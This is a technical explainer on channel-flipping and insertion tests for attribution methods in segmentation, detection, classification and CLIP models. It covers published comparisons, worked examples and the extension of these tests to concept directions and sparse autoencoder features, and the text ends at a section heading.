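For a score averaged over layers, we should first average each prediction's areas over the layers and then compute the standard error from the 100 averages. The 2,000 areas from 20 layers aren't independent, because a prediction with a high logit tends to have large areas in many layers. Treating them as independent could make the standard error too small by a factor of up to 4.5. Boxes from the same photograph aren't independent either.

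A bootstrap handles both problems. We draw whole photographs at random with replacement until we have as many as before, recompute the difference between the two methods, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of these differences estimates the standard error, and the procedure also works for normalised scores. But this standard error measures only how much the result depends on the choice of images. Another training run of the same network, or another choice of layers, could change which method scores better.

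### What an area leaves out

Different curves can have the same area. Suppose flipping four channels one at a time lowers the output by running totals of 6, 6, 6 and 10 with one method, and 1, 7, 10 and 10 with another. Both AOCs are 5.75. The first method ranked a very important channel first, followed by two that lowered the output no further. The second started with a minor channel, but its next two made up the difference. The first method is therefore better for identifying the most important channel.

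Dreyer and colleagues found this in real networks. LRP-epsilon, the gradient and GradCAM often caused the steepest change at first, but LRP-gamma and LRP-z-plus often did better as more channels were removed.

The area also gives little extra weight to the top of the ranking. In the formula for additive layers, the first of 512 channels has a weight of 0.999 and the 26th has a weight of 0.950. Moving the most important channel from first place to 26th therefore reduces its contribution to the area by only about 5 per cent, even though a person reading the explanation may look at only the top five channels. Reporting the drop after the first 1, 5 and 10 per cent of channels alongside the area fixes this.

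Inactive channels make the problem worse. Suppose only 50 of the 512 channels are active in an image, and each adds a positive amount to the logit. Any ranking that lists those 50 first scores at least 90 per cent of the total layer effect, however badly it orders them. Edin and colleagues suspect a similar dilution in long texts, where most words have no effect when removed. Skipping the inactive channels would spread the scores out again, but it would also hide a fault of gradient rankings, which can put inactive channels near the top.

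### When a low area is good

Many papers report the area under the flipping curve instead of the area over it, so a lower score is better. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) uses this convention, as does the deletion metric that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced for pixels. Edin and colleagues also report sufficiency, a measure from text research that removes the lowest-scored features first and averages the drop, which should be small for a good explanation.

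We can convert between all of these if the tests use the same replacement value and the same predictions. The last column below shows the trapezoid formula applied to gradient times activation in the four-channel example, where F₀ = 7, I₀ = 0 and T = 7.

| Score | Better when | Equal to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOC | high | AOC | 5.625 |
| area under the flipping curve | low | F₀ − AOC | 1.375 |
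| AUC, measured from I₀ | high | AUC | 8.625 |
| area under the insertion curve, measured from zero | high | I₀ + AUC | 8.625 |
| sufficiency | low | T − AUC | −1.625 |

The conversion for sufficiency works because removing the lowest-scored channels first is insertion in reverse. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) uses the same relation between its removal and generation curves for words.

A low deletion area on the probability scale can be read as roughly the share of pixels that must be deleted before the network stops recognising the object. For example, Hama and colleagues interpret an area of 0.27 for a confidently classified albatross as having to delete about 27 per cent of the pixels. This works because the probability starts near 1 and ends near 0. Logit areas can't be read this way because logits have no fixed scale. The result also depends heavily on the replacement value. Hama and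 colleagues got 0.27 by replacing pixels with black, but the same ranking scored 0.98 when they used a blurred copy of the image.

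## What the tests have found in segmentation, detection and classification networks

Three studies have used these tests to compare scoring methods across nine networks. Ranking channels by an attribution score nearly always worked better than ranking them by activation, but the best attribution method varied between networks. All three studies come from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, where some of LRP's developers work, so other groups still need to check LRP's good results.

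### Four networks and six scoring methods

Dreyer and colleagues published the broadest comparison in 2023. It includes two segmentation networks, a UNet that labels street scenes from the Cityscapes data set and a DeepLabV3+ that labels objects in photographs from Pascal VOC 2012. The other two networks, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, detect objects in COCO 2017, a large collection of everyday photographs.

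The UNet was fairly weak. According to the preprint by Dreyer and colleagues, it labelled 74.7 per cent of pixels correctly and had a mean intersection over union of 35.1 per cent. This doesn't invalidate the tests, since an explanation can be faithful to a bad prediction, but a better UNet might use its channels differently.

Each cell below gives the flipping score (AOC) followed by the insertion score (AUC), and higher is better for both. The columns have different logit scales, so scores can only be compared within a column.

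| Channels ranked by | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-epsilon | 4.54 / 5.38 | 3.25 / 3.29 | 2.43 / 2.79 | 1.42 / 1.42 |
| LRP-gamma | 4.51 / 5.16 | 2.78 / 2.75 | 2.07 / 2.63 | 1.34 / 1.72 |
| LRP-z-plus | 4.24 / 4.64 | 2.52 / 2.62 | 1.89 / 2.49 | 1.23 / 1.66 |
| GradCAM | 4.41 / 5.27 | 3.79 / 3.91 | 1.81 / 2.37 | 1.11 / 1.25 |
| gradient | 4.45 / 5.25 | 3.66 / 3.77 | 1.81 / 2.36 | 1.10 / 1.23 |
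| activation | 2.83 / 3.49 | 2.10 / 2.36 | 1.49 / 2.17 | 0.82 / 1.14 |

LRP-epsilon scores best in five of the eight comparisons. GradCAM scores best in both tests on DeepLabV3+, and LRP-gamma scores best in the insertion test on YOLOv6. Activation scores worst in all eight, and its flipping scores are 55 to 62 per cent of the best score on each network.

Activation's last place on YOLOv6 depends on how we turn a channel's activations into one number. The preprint tested both the largest activation and the mean over positions, and the published figures closely match those for the largest activation. On YOLOv6, the mean scored 1.35 on insertion in the preprint, above the gradient's 1.19 and just below LRP-epsilon's 1.37. Using the mean didn't help on the other three networks.

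### The best method on the UNet changed between versions

On the UNet, the five attribution methods have flipping scores between 4.24 and 4.54, and LRP-epsilon leads LRP-gamma by only 0.03. In the preprint, the order was different:

| Channels ranked by | Flipping, preprint | Flipping, published | Insertion, preprint | Insertion, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-epsilon | 4.32 | 4.54 | 5.18 | 5.38 |
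| LRP-gamma | 4.90 | 4.51 | 5.54 | 5.16 |
| LRP-z-plus | 4.57 | 4.24 | 4.96 | 4.64 |
| gradient | 4.81 | 4.45 | 5.65 | 5.25 |
| largest activation | 3.03 | 2.83 | 3.72 | 3.49 |

In the preprint, LRP-gamma ranked first on concept flipping, the gradient ranked first on concept insertion, and LRP-epsilon had the lowest flipping score of the four attribution methods. In the published version, LRP-epsilon ranks first on both tests.

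Between the two versions, LRP's starting relevance in segmentation networks changed from ones to logits, which should help LRP-epsilon. But scores also changed for activation, which doesn't depend on the starting relevance. Scores for every method except LRP-epsilon fell by 6 to 8 per cent, which suggests another cause, perhaps a different random choice of predictions. LRP-epsilon's scores changed by at most 0.02 on DeepLabV3+, even though it is also a segmentation network.

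The UNet results are therefore poor evidence for choosing LRP-epsilon over LRP-gamma or the gradient. The results on the other networks look more stable, since none of their scores changed by more than 0.05 between versions. GradCAM's flipping lead of 0.54 over LRP-epsilon on DeepLabV3+ is much larger than those changes, as is LRP-epsilon's lead of 0.36 over LRP-gamma on YOLOv5.

### Why GradCAM might lead on DeepLabV3+ and trail on the detectors

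The gradient and GradCAM have nearly equal scores on three of the networks. Both do better than LRP-epsilon on DeepLabV3+ but worse on the two detectors. This may be because both pool a channel's gradient over the whole image, which discards information about where the output depends on the channel.

That should matter less in segmentation than in detection, because a mask can cover much of the image. Pooling may even cancel some of the gradient noise in segmentation. This explanation is a guess, however, and the UNet results give it little support, because all three methods perform about equally well on that network.

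Dreyer and colleagues take the shrinking areas across the layers of the UNet's encoder as a sign that the network detects many of its features in the early layers. Where shortcuts bypass a layer, removing its channels takes away less of the output even if they are ranked perfectly, so smaller areas don't mean that the methods rank deep channels badly.

### Floods and cars seen from a drone

Heydari and colleagues repeated both tests in March 2026 on drone footage of a flood in Germany's Ahr valley. They used PIDNet to segment the flood water and YOLOv6s6, a larger relative of the YOLOv6 above, to detect cars. PIDNet reached a mean intersection over union of 83.3 per cent on 244 validation images. The detector was much weaker, with an F1 score for cars of 0.57 out of 1. This score combines the share of cars the detector found with the share of its detections that were right.

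On 100 validation samples, LRP-epsilon, the gradient and GradCAM did best. Activation was only slightly better than a random order. The top three methods also did well in the 2023 study, although the gradient and GradCAM trailed all three LRP rules on that study's detectors. Heydari and colleagues give the areas only in graphs.

LRP-epsilon led the other LRP rules in the 2023 flipping tests, and z-plus had the lowest score of the three on every network. However, evaluations that use object locations or ground-truth masks have found that rules such as z-plus should generally be preferred for convolutional vision networks.

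These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the tests can measure different things. Mask-based evaluations check where in the image a heatmap places relevance, while concept flipping checks how a method ranks channels by their relevance summed over all positions. The z-plus rule can give a clean heatmap of a car and still rank the channels poorly, because it ignores negative contributions.

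### Ranking by a class prototype

The third study tested classifiers and ranked channels using groups of training images instead of the image under test. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) compute each channel's relevance for every training image of a class, then group images with similar relevances using a Gaussian mixture model, as Heydari and colleagues later did for cars. The centre of each group is a prototype, a typical pattern of channel use for that class. A class can have several prototypes, such as one for flamingos standing in water and another for flamingos seen close up.

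The prototypes were tested by finding the one nearest to a new image, setting channels to zero in that prototype's order and measuring the change in the class logit. The test covered 20 ImageNet classes on three networks, and the areas were averaged over layers (higher is better).

| Prototypes built from | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-epsilon | 12.2 | 14.2 | 7.4 |
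| gradient times activation | 12.2 | 14.2 | 6.7 |
| LRP, composite | 12.6 | 13.6 | 7.5 |
| guided backpropagation | 12.0 | 13.0 | 6.0 |
| largest activation | 11.9 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| mean activation | 11.1 | 13.1 | 5.9 |

Composite LRP uses different rules in different layers. Guided backpropagation is a variant of gradient times activation that discards negative gradients at each ReLU. The standard errors are between 0.02 and 0.12, so most of the larger gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

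LRP-epsilon and gradient times activation have the same scores on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, as expected, because the two methods are equivalent in ReLU networks. They are not equivalent in EfficientNet, which uses SiLU, and LRP-epsilon's score there is better by 0.7.

Dreyer and colleagues conclude that relevance scores are more faithful than activations. This holds for both versions of LRP and for gradient times activation, but not for guided backpropagation, which scores below the largest activation on EfficientNet and slightly below the mean activation on ResNet-18.

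Activation also comes much closer to the best methods here than in the segmentation and detection networks. The better of its two versions reaches 94 per cent of the best score on VGG-16, 92 per cent on ResNet-18 and 84 per cent on EfficientNet. There are at least two possible reasons:

- An ImageNet photograph often shows one main object, so the most active channels are more likely to matter for the predicted class. A street scene contains many objects, and activation can't tell which of them we are asking about.
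- Averaging over many images of a class lowers the rank of channels that respond to something in only a few of them. A prototype built from activations therefore avoids some of the mistakes that activation makes on a single image.

The study changed both the kind of image and the source of the ranking, so it can't separate these explanations. These percentages also understate activation's disadvantage, because even a random order has a positive score if the layer supports the class. Neither this table nor the one for the four segmentation and detection networks includes a random order, so we can't subtract its score.

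Dreyer and colleagues found that using more prototypes improved the test result when they removed only the top 10 per cent of channels, but made no significant improvement when they removed all of them. With more prototypes, the nearest one should resemble the image more closely. A specific prototype is better for finding the first few channels, while a general one seems better for ordering the rest.

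This resembles the segmentation and detection study, where LRP-epsilon and the gradient methods often did better at the start and LRP-gamma and LRP-z-plus often did better by the end. Dreyer and colleagues explain that the gradient captures how the network responds to small changes, while LRP-gamma and LRP-z-plus filter out noise and give a more global picture.

### Is a faithful ranking harder to read?

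A faithful ranking can still be hard for a person to use, for instance if hundreds of channels have similar scores. Dreyer and colleagues measured this difficulty in two ways. For both, according to the preprint, they first rescale the scores in a layer so that their absolute values add up to one.

The first measure is variation, or how much a channel's score changes between predictions of the same class. For a class with nₛ predictions and a layer with n channels, it is

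σ = (1/n) · Σⱼ √( Σᵢ (Rⱼ(xᵢ) − R̄ⱼ)² / (nₛ − 1) ),

where Rⱼ(xᵢ) is channel j's score for prediction i and R̄ⱼ is its average over the class. They average σ over all classes. The second measure is the share of channels that we need, starting with the largest absolute scores, to cover 80 per cent of the total. Lower is better for both.

The table gives the variation followed by the share of channels, both in per cent.

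| Channels ranked by | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-epsilon | 0.84 / 26.5 | 0.65 / 37.8 | 0.73 / 34.9 | 0.94 / 23.1 |
| LRP-gamma | 0.72 / 22.2 | 0.28 / 34.0 | 0.48 / 41.0 | 0.57 / 18.1 |
| LRP-z-plus | 0.48 / 26.9 | 0.19 / 42.8 | 0.27 / 52.4 | 0.40 / 22.4 |
| GradCAM | 0.81 / 27.1 | 0.60 / 28.3 | 0.89 / 25.0 | 0.96 / 13.8 |
| gradient | 0.72 / 33.2 | 0.56 / 42.7 | 0.87 / 36.7 | 0.97 / 28.4 |
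| activation | 0.28 / 61.4 | 0.09 / 63.2 | 0.15 / 68.3 | 0.23 / 45.9 |

Among the three LRP rules, higher flipping scores come with more variation. On every network, LRP-z-plus has the lowest flipping score and varies least, LRP-gamma is in the middle on both measures, and LRP-epsilon has the highest score and varies most. Dreyer and colleagues recommend LRP-gamma as a good compromise in most cases. Depending on the network, its flipping score is 1 to 15 per cent lower than LRP-epsilon's, and its variation is 14 to 57 per cent lower.

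Activation is the least faithful method and also needs the most channels, so there is no trade-off between faithfulness and the number of channels. In a YOLOv6 layer with 512 channels, we would have to look at about 235 of them to cover 80 per cent of the activation, compared with about 71 for GradCAM. On DeepLabV3+, GradCAM has the best scores on both tests and needs the fewest channels.

A weakness of both measures is that they use only the scores and don't test them against the network. A method that gave every channel the same score for every image would have zero variation, but its scores would be useless. Activation comes closer to this than the other methods, because it spreads its total over many channels. A method that gave all its relevance to one wrong channel would need only that channel to reach 80 per cent.

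Some of the variation may also be real, although Dreyer and colleagues treat it as a sign of noise. A network may recognise one horse by a hurdle and another by its mane, and a faithful method should then give the two predictions different scores. The prototype study assumes such differences when it allows several patterns of channel use per class.

Noise probably still contributes. LRP-epsilon and gradient scores varied especially widely in early layers, where heatmaps are also known to be noisy. A common remedy is to use LRP-epsilon in the later layers and a more stable rule, such as z-plus, in the earlier ones. However, the preprint also found noisy LRP-epsilon scores in layer 20 of the UNet, so this combination may not always produce stable channel scores.

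Dreyer and colleagues tested such a mixture of rules, composite LRP, in the prototype study, and their results also show no simple trade-off. To measure stability, they built prototypes from different subsets of the data and compared them. Composite LRP was more stable than LRP-epsilon on all three networks, with similarities of 98 to 99 per cent compared with 91 to 96 per cent. It also had higher flipping scores on two of the three. But it spread relevance over more channels, which made its prototypes harder to read.

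Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that simplifications made for interpretability inevitably reduce faithfulness. The explanations they study re-express part of a network in terms of concepts, and they check them with a surrogate that computes the output from those concepts. A simpler surrogate can leave out some of what the network does. Channel rankings don't replace any part of the network, so this argument doesn't show that a ranking must become less faithful as it becomes easier to read.

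### Flipping channels to check one claim

We can also flip selected channels without testing a whole ranking. If an explanation suggests that a network recognises frisbees partly by dogs in the image, we can switch off the dog channels and see whether the frisbee score falls.

Achtibat and colleagues tested how a VGG-16 used the watermark on a photograph of a safe. They found the channels in a late layer that were most relevant in the region around the watermark. The images for which these channels were most relevant showed that the network used them to detect the white strokes of written characters. The team then set 20 of the channels to zero, one after another, and concluded that the channels helped the network but weren't decisive for the class "safe".

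The result doesn't show exactly how much the network relied on the watermark. Some of the layer's other channels may also respond to it, so the network could still have been using it. The 20 channels may also respond to things other than watermarks, so the fall in confidence might not be entirely due to the watermark.

At least one of these channels has other uses. Channel 361 was relevant to the watermarks in pictures of several other classes, including whistles, mops and can openers, but the network also used it for a puma's whiskers and spiders' webs. Achtibat and colleagues therefore warn that permanently deleting such channels could harm performance on other classes. They also mention another example in which the network depended strongly on such artefacts, so the mild result for the safe doesn't apply to every image.

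Dreyer and colleagues checked the frisbee claim on YOLOv6. To find channels that bring background into a class's detections, they calculated a context score, the share of a channel's positive relevance that lies outside the object's box. A score near 1 means nearly all the channel's evidence comes from the surroundings.

They tested the context scores by changing the background, for example to grey or random noise, and measuring how much each channel's relevance changed. This change had a correlation of 69.4 per cent with the scores from their own heatmaps, 65.1 per cent with those from activation and 24.7 per cent with those from GradCAM. But the test only compares relevance with relevance and doesn't show that the background channels affect the prediction, so it is useful to flip those channels as well.

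Flipping the dog channels in pictures with both a frisbee and a dog lowered the frisbee logit by about 6 per cent. In pictures without a dog, the logit did not change significantly, so general damage to the network is an unlikely explanation for the drop.

A drop of 6 per cent is small, though. If the logit were 3, it would fall to 2.82, and the probability would go from 95.3 to 94.4 per cent. Yet when Dreyer and colleagues painted the dog out of one picture, the network missed the frisbee altogether. There are several possible reasons for the difference:

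- They flipped only three of the layer's 512 channels, and others may also carry information about the dog.
- The layer is one of several parallel operations in its block, so the rest of the block could still pass on some of the same information.
- Painting over the dog may have changed the picture in other ways that made the frisbee harder to detect.

They ran the same check on people and surfboards. Flipping "person" channels lowered the surfboard score more than flipping "surfboard" channels lowered the person score. In a few pictures, flipping just three channels made the network miss the surfboard. This asymmetry fits the training data, in which 97 per cent of surfboards appear with a person but only 5 per cent of people appear with a surfboard.

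A ranking test compares one order of channels with other orders on the same images, and it works even if no one knows what the channels respond to. The frisbee check compares the same three channels on two kinds of images, and it works only if they really are dog channels. It can succeed even if the scoring method ranks the other 509 channels badly, so success is only weak evidence that the method is faithful in general.

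The frisbee check would be stronger if we also flipped three other channels that are just as active in the same dog pictures but have little relevance for the frisbee. If that also lowered the frisbee logit by 6 per cent, the original drop wouldn't be evidence that the network relies on the dog.

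## How the tests change for directions and sparse features

Some newer explanations score patterns of activation that run across many channels, rather than individual channels, and treat each pattern as one concept. We can flip and insert these patterns too, but we first have to split the layer's activations into patterns, then rebuild the activations after each removal. The rebuilt activations rarely match the originals exactly, which adds a source of error that channel tests don't have.

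### Why a channel can be the wrong unit

In the VGG-16 that Achtibat and colleagues studied, channel 361 responded to watermarks, a puma's whiskers and spiders' webs, so zeroing it removes evidence for all three. The same network had four channels for buttons and keys, and zeroing one of them may remove only part of that concept.

One explanation, known as superposition, is that a network learns more concepts than a layer has channels, so it has to store each concept as a combination of channels, and these combinations overlap. The natural unit is then a direction, which is a list of numbers giving how strongly the concept activates each channel. In a layer with three channels, a concept with the direction (2, 1, 0) activates the first channel twice as strongly as the second and does not activate the third.

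*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether learned directions are more consistent than channels. Its consistency score is the similarity between the image parts that activate a concept, as measured by a separate vision model, minus the similarity between randomly chosen parts. In the last block of a ResNet-50, channels scored 0.09 on average and learned directions scored 0.37. This supports using directions as units, but a consistent direction may still have no effect on the output, so directions need the same tests as channels.

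### Finding the directions

Put the activations of many images into a matrix A, with one row per image and one column per channel. The aim is to find k directions, the columns of a matrix V, and a matrix of coefficients U such that

A ≈ UVᵀ.

For a single image with activations a, this means a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ. The coefficient uᵢ states how much of direction vᵢ the image contains. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that the common methods all solve this problem and differ only in their constraints:

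- k-means clustering gives each image exactly one direction.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be at right angles, and allows negative coefficients.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in U or V, so concepts can only add to each other.
- A sparse autoencoder uses a small neural network to compute the coefficients, most of which are zero.

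A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the activations into coefficients, usually called features or latents. There are often many times more coefficients than channels. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by its direction and adds up the results, usually with a constant. Researchers train both parts on the activations of an already trained vision network, so that the decoder's output is as close as possible to the encoder's input while only a few coefficients are active. Some versions limit the number of active coefficients by keeping only the largest, say 64 of 30,000, and setting the rest to zero.

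Zero is a sensible replacement value for NMF coefficients and sparse features because it normally means "not detected", as it does for a channel after a ReLU. This helps in the residual stream of a vision transformer, where zero has no special meaning for a single coordinate. PCA coefficients lack this advantage because they can be positive or negative.

### The changed procedure

1. Run the network up to the chosen layer and save the activations.
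2. Compute the coefficients. In a convolutional layer, there is one set for each position, unless we first average the channels over positions.
3. Score each concept for the chosen output and sort the concepts once.
4. Set the first concept's coefficient to zero at every position.
5. Rebuild the activations from the remaining coefficients and run the rest of the network on them.
6. Record the output, then continue with the next concept.

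Insertion starts with all coefficients at zero and restores them in the same order. The same scoring methods apply. By the chain rule, the gradient for a coefficient uᵢ is the dot product, over channels, of the concept's direction vᵢ and the activation gradient g, so gradient times activation becomes uᵢ(vᵢ · g).

Suppose a layer has three channels with activations a = (5, 2, 1), and two concepts have directions (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The best coefficients are 2 and 1, which rebuild the activations as (5, 2, 0). Zeroing the first coefficient leaves (1, 0, 0). This turns the second channel off but keeps the part of the first that belongs to the other concept. Switching off whole channels could not do this, because it would leave the first channel at either 5 or 0.

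### What the reconstruction leaves out

The rebuilt activations in this example are missing the third channel's value of 1. Suppose the rest of the network computes f = max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 4a₃). The intact activations give 5 + 2 − 4 = 3, but the rebuilt ones give 5 + 2 = 7, so the curve starts at 7 instead of the network's actual output.

We can avoid this by computing the error ε, the original activations minus the rebuilt ones, and adding it back after every removal. The curve then starts at the intact output:

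| | All concepts on | Concept 1 off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|
| error left out | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| error added back | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the first concept lowers the output by 6 in the first row and by 3 in the second, but only the second number describes a change to the original network.

For a sparse autoencoder, the hook needs only a few lines. This version assumes that the channels are in the last dimension of the output, as in a transformer:

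```python
def hook(module, inputs, output):
    u = sae.encode(output)
    error = output - sae.decode(u)
    return sae.decode(u * keep) + error
```

As before, `keep` holds a 1 or a 0 for each concept.

The errors in practice can be large. Fel and colleagues measured them in the last layer of three classifiers, using 16,000 images from each of ten ImageNet classes:

| Relative error | EfficientNetV2 | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 |
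|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| NMF | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| k-means | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

If these figures are the usual ratio of lengths, the part that NMF misses in the ResNet-50 is more than half as long as the activations. The output may change by less than half, because the rest of the network may not depend on much of what is missing, but we can't know this without checking.

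PCA necessarily has the smallest reconstruction error for a given number of directions. But its directions changed more than any other method's when Fel and colleagues extracted them from different subsets of the images. Its reconstructions of activations after a ReLU can also include negative values, which the later layers have never received. A small reconstruction error is therefore not enough to make a decomposition suitable for these tests.

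If the error contains evidence for the class, adding it back keeps that evidence in place throughout the test, so flipping can't remove it and insertion starts with it already there. We can check for this by removing the error alone, as if it were one more concept. In the example, this raises the output from 3 to 7, a larger change than removing either concept causes. At a minimum, a paper should report both the intact output and the output of the full reconstruction.

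All rankings of the same concepts share the same error, so it matters much less when we compare scoring methods than when we compare decompositions. Even without any error, a decomposition with a few large concepts can have a steeper curve than one with many small ones, because each step removes more. In the extreme case, a single direction that contained all of an image's activations would bring the output to its final value in one step.

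### CRAFT

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, were among those who ran deletion and insertion on directions. They collected the images that a network assigned to a class, correctly or not, and cut random crops from them. They then averaged each channel over positions and applied NMF to the result, so a concept such as "grass" is the same at the top and the bottom of an image.

To score the concepts, they multiply each coefficient by its own random number between 0 and 1, run the rest of the network, and repeat this many times. The score is the total Sobol index,

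Sᵢ = E[variance of the output when only concept i's number changes] / total variance of the output,

where E averages over the random numbers of the other concepts. The index includes interactions, so a concept that matters only in combination with another still gets credit.

They compared the Sobol ranking with the ranking from TCAV, an earlier method based on the gradient along a concept's direction. On more than 100,000 images, the Sobol ranking produced steeper curves in both deletion and insertion. They report the same result for three other ways of finding the directions.

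TCAV is a weak baseline, though, because it measures how sensitive the output is to a concept and ignores how much of the concept the image contains, as the bare gradient does for channels. Gradient times coefficient would have been a stronger comparison. The Sobol index is also flawed for this test because it is based on variance, which has no sign. A concept that strongly lowers the class output gets a high index, so it is removed early, and the output rises.

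### C-Deletion, C-Insertion and the penultimate layer

Fel and colleagues (2023) named the two tests C-Deletion and C-Insertion and used them to compare eight scoring methods. They report the area under the curve, so a lower score is better for C-Deletion. They describe C-Insertion in the main text as adding concepts in increasing order of importance, but the algorithm in their appendix sorts the most important first, as in ordinary concept insertion.

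They tested four blocks of a ResNet-50 on ten ImageNet classes. Averaged over the eight methods, both scores improved towards the end of the network. Raw areas from different layers aren't directly comparable, but a third measure, which also improved in the later blocks, supports the trend. It removes random sets of concepts and correlates the drop in output with the sum of the removed concepts' scores, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the drops.

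The penultimate layer is a special case. The class logit y there is a weighted sum of the activations, y = a · w + b, so after the decomposition

y = u₁(v₁ · w) + u₂(v₂ · w) + … + uₖ(vₖ · w) + b.

Each concept contributes a fixed amount, cᵢ = uᵢ(vᵢ · w), regardless of which other concepts are present. After m steps of insertion, the output is b plus the sum of the m contributions restored so far. This sum is highest when those are the m largest contributions, so inserting concepts in descending order of contribution gives the highest possible curve at every step. By the same reasoning, deleting them in that order gives the lowest possible curve. Fel and colleagues prove this using matroids, a class of mathematical structures in which taking the best remaining item at each step leads to the best total.

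According to their theorem, gradient times coefficient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all produce this optimal order. Occlusion scores a concept by removing it and measuring the drop in the output. RISE scores a concept by averaging the output over many random masks that leave it on. Suppose three concepts have coefficients of 8, 1 and 5, the logit changes by 0.5, 3 and −1 per unit of each, and b is 0. The contributions are then 4, 3 and −5, so the full output is 2.

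| Score | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Order | Deletion curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient times coefficient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion | 4 | 3 | −5 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, −2, −5, 0 |
| RISE | 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, −2, −5, 0 |
| gradient | 0.5 | 3 | −1 | 2, 1, 3 | 2, −1, −5, 0 |
| Sobol index | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 7, 3, 0 |

The gradient gives concept 2 too high a score, since that concept is influential but barely present. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the coefficients, gives the same scores here. VarGrad, the variance of those noisy gradients, is zero for every concept because the gradient of a linear function is constant. The Sobol index is proportional to the squared contribution in this layer, so the concept that counts against the class ranks first.

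(In the appendix, the formula for Integrated Gradients comes out at half the contribution. The factor of a half looks like a slip, since the method's scores should add up to the change in output, but it doesn't affect the order.)

By the theorem, if two of the four methods produce different C-Deletion curves in the penultimate layer, apart from ties or sampling noise, the code has a bug. Because the curves should match, the tests can't show which of the four methods is better in that layer. The result also applies to channels, the special case where each direction contains a single channel. This is the additive case, in which flipping and insertion agree.

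The guarantee covers only the order of the concepts, and only for the logit computed from the rebuilt activations. Two decompositions can split the same activations into very different concepts, and each can have its own optimal order. A perfect order in the penultimate layer is therefore not evidence that the concepts are the right ones.

### Why the guarantee ends there

In earlier layers, a concept passes through ReLUs and other non-linear functions before it reaches the logit, so its effect depends on which other concepts are on. Directions can therefore be substitutes for each other, like two of the channels in the four-channel example. Because contributions aren't fixed, taking the largest one first can be a mistake, and the four methods can disagree.

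The decomposition's reconstruction error also complicates the tests in these layers. When the rest of the network is linear, the error shifts every point on the curve by the same amount. After a ReLU, it can change the size of each drop, as in the example with an intact output of 3.

### Sparse features in CLIP

The CLIP model turns images and texts into vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space. To classify an image, we compare its embedding with that of each class name, and the class output y is the cosine of the angle between the two. The cosine divides by the length of the image embedding, so even the last layer is not linear in the sense of the theorem. A layer normalisation before that step has a similar effect.

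Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 30,000 features on the output of CLIP's last transformer block. At most 64 features are active in any image. They compared six ways of ordering the features:

| Order | Score for feature j |
|---|---|
| activation times gradient | activation aⱼ times ∂y/∂aⱼ |
| Integrated Gradients | the same idea, with gradients from ten steps between zero and aⱼ |
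| Logit Lens | cosine between the feature's direction and the class name |
| activation times Logit Lens | the product of the two |
| energy | activation alone, since all directions have length 1 |
| random | random order of the active features |

The test covered 100 ImageNet classes with 50 images each. Deletion set each image's ten highest-scored features to zero, one after another, and recorded the cosine. Insertion started with all features at zero and restored the highest-scored ones. A global version of deletion used the average scores for a class to set one order for all of its images.

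For the main model, a ViT-L/14, they report that activation times gradient caused the largest drop in deletion and the fastest recovery in insertion. The results are less clear-cut in their appendix, which adds other CLIP models. Activation times Logit Lens performed about as well in deletion but often did worse in insertion. Integrated Gradients generally did best after more features had been turned off, but it takes about ten times as much computation.

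Energy did poorly, much as activation did for channels. In the two largest models, the most active feature sometimes contributed nothing to the output or lowered it. A random order did worst in every setting. It was a stricter control than usual because it contained only active features.

A feature's activation and its match with the text aren't enough to predict how removing it changes the cosine, because the cosine also depends on the length of the whole embedding. For example, without the layer normalisation, an image embedding might consist of two features at right angles, with activations of 3 and 4, and the class name might point in the direction of the first. The embedding has length 5, so the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. Removing the first feature lowers the cosine to 0, and removing the second raises it to 1.

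Activation times Logit Lens scores these features 3 and 0, so it treats the second as neutral. Activation times gradient, in this simplified case, is

(aⱼ / ‖x‖) · (cos(vⱼ, t) − y · cos(vⱼ, x)),

where x is the image embedding and t is the text embedding. The subtracted term accounts for the way a feature pulls the image embedding towards itself. The scores are 0.384 and −0.384, which have the right signs.

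Making the whole embedding longer or shorter doesn't change the cosine, so the scores of all its parts, including the constant and the reconstruction error, must add up to zero. For CLIP, we therefore can't check an implementation by testing whether the scores add up to the output.

The example also suggests why activation times Logit Lens does worse in insertion. If the embedding contains only the first restored feature, the cosine depends on that feature's direction, not its activation. Dreyer and colleagues likewise suggest that alignment matters more than activation in the early steps.

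The global order depended heavily on the images used to compute it. Averaging the scores over 500 random images instead of images of the class made every method that uses such averages do much worse. Logit Lens, which needs no images and so was unaffected, then came out best. The better result for class images is also somewhat inflated, because the same 50 images were used to compute the order and to test it. A separate set of images from the class would be a fairer check.

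In a case study on skin lesions, the team checked individual features by editing the images. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of a medical CLIP model, and two of the most influential features encoded a red or pink hue. Making the images redder cut accuracy on melanomas from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent and raised it on other lesions from 68.1 to 82.8 per cent. Reconstruction error can't explain this result, because the check doesn't rebuild any activations. But making an image redder may also change other features, so the changes in accuracy don't measure the effect of those two alone.

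### Building the features into the network

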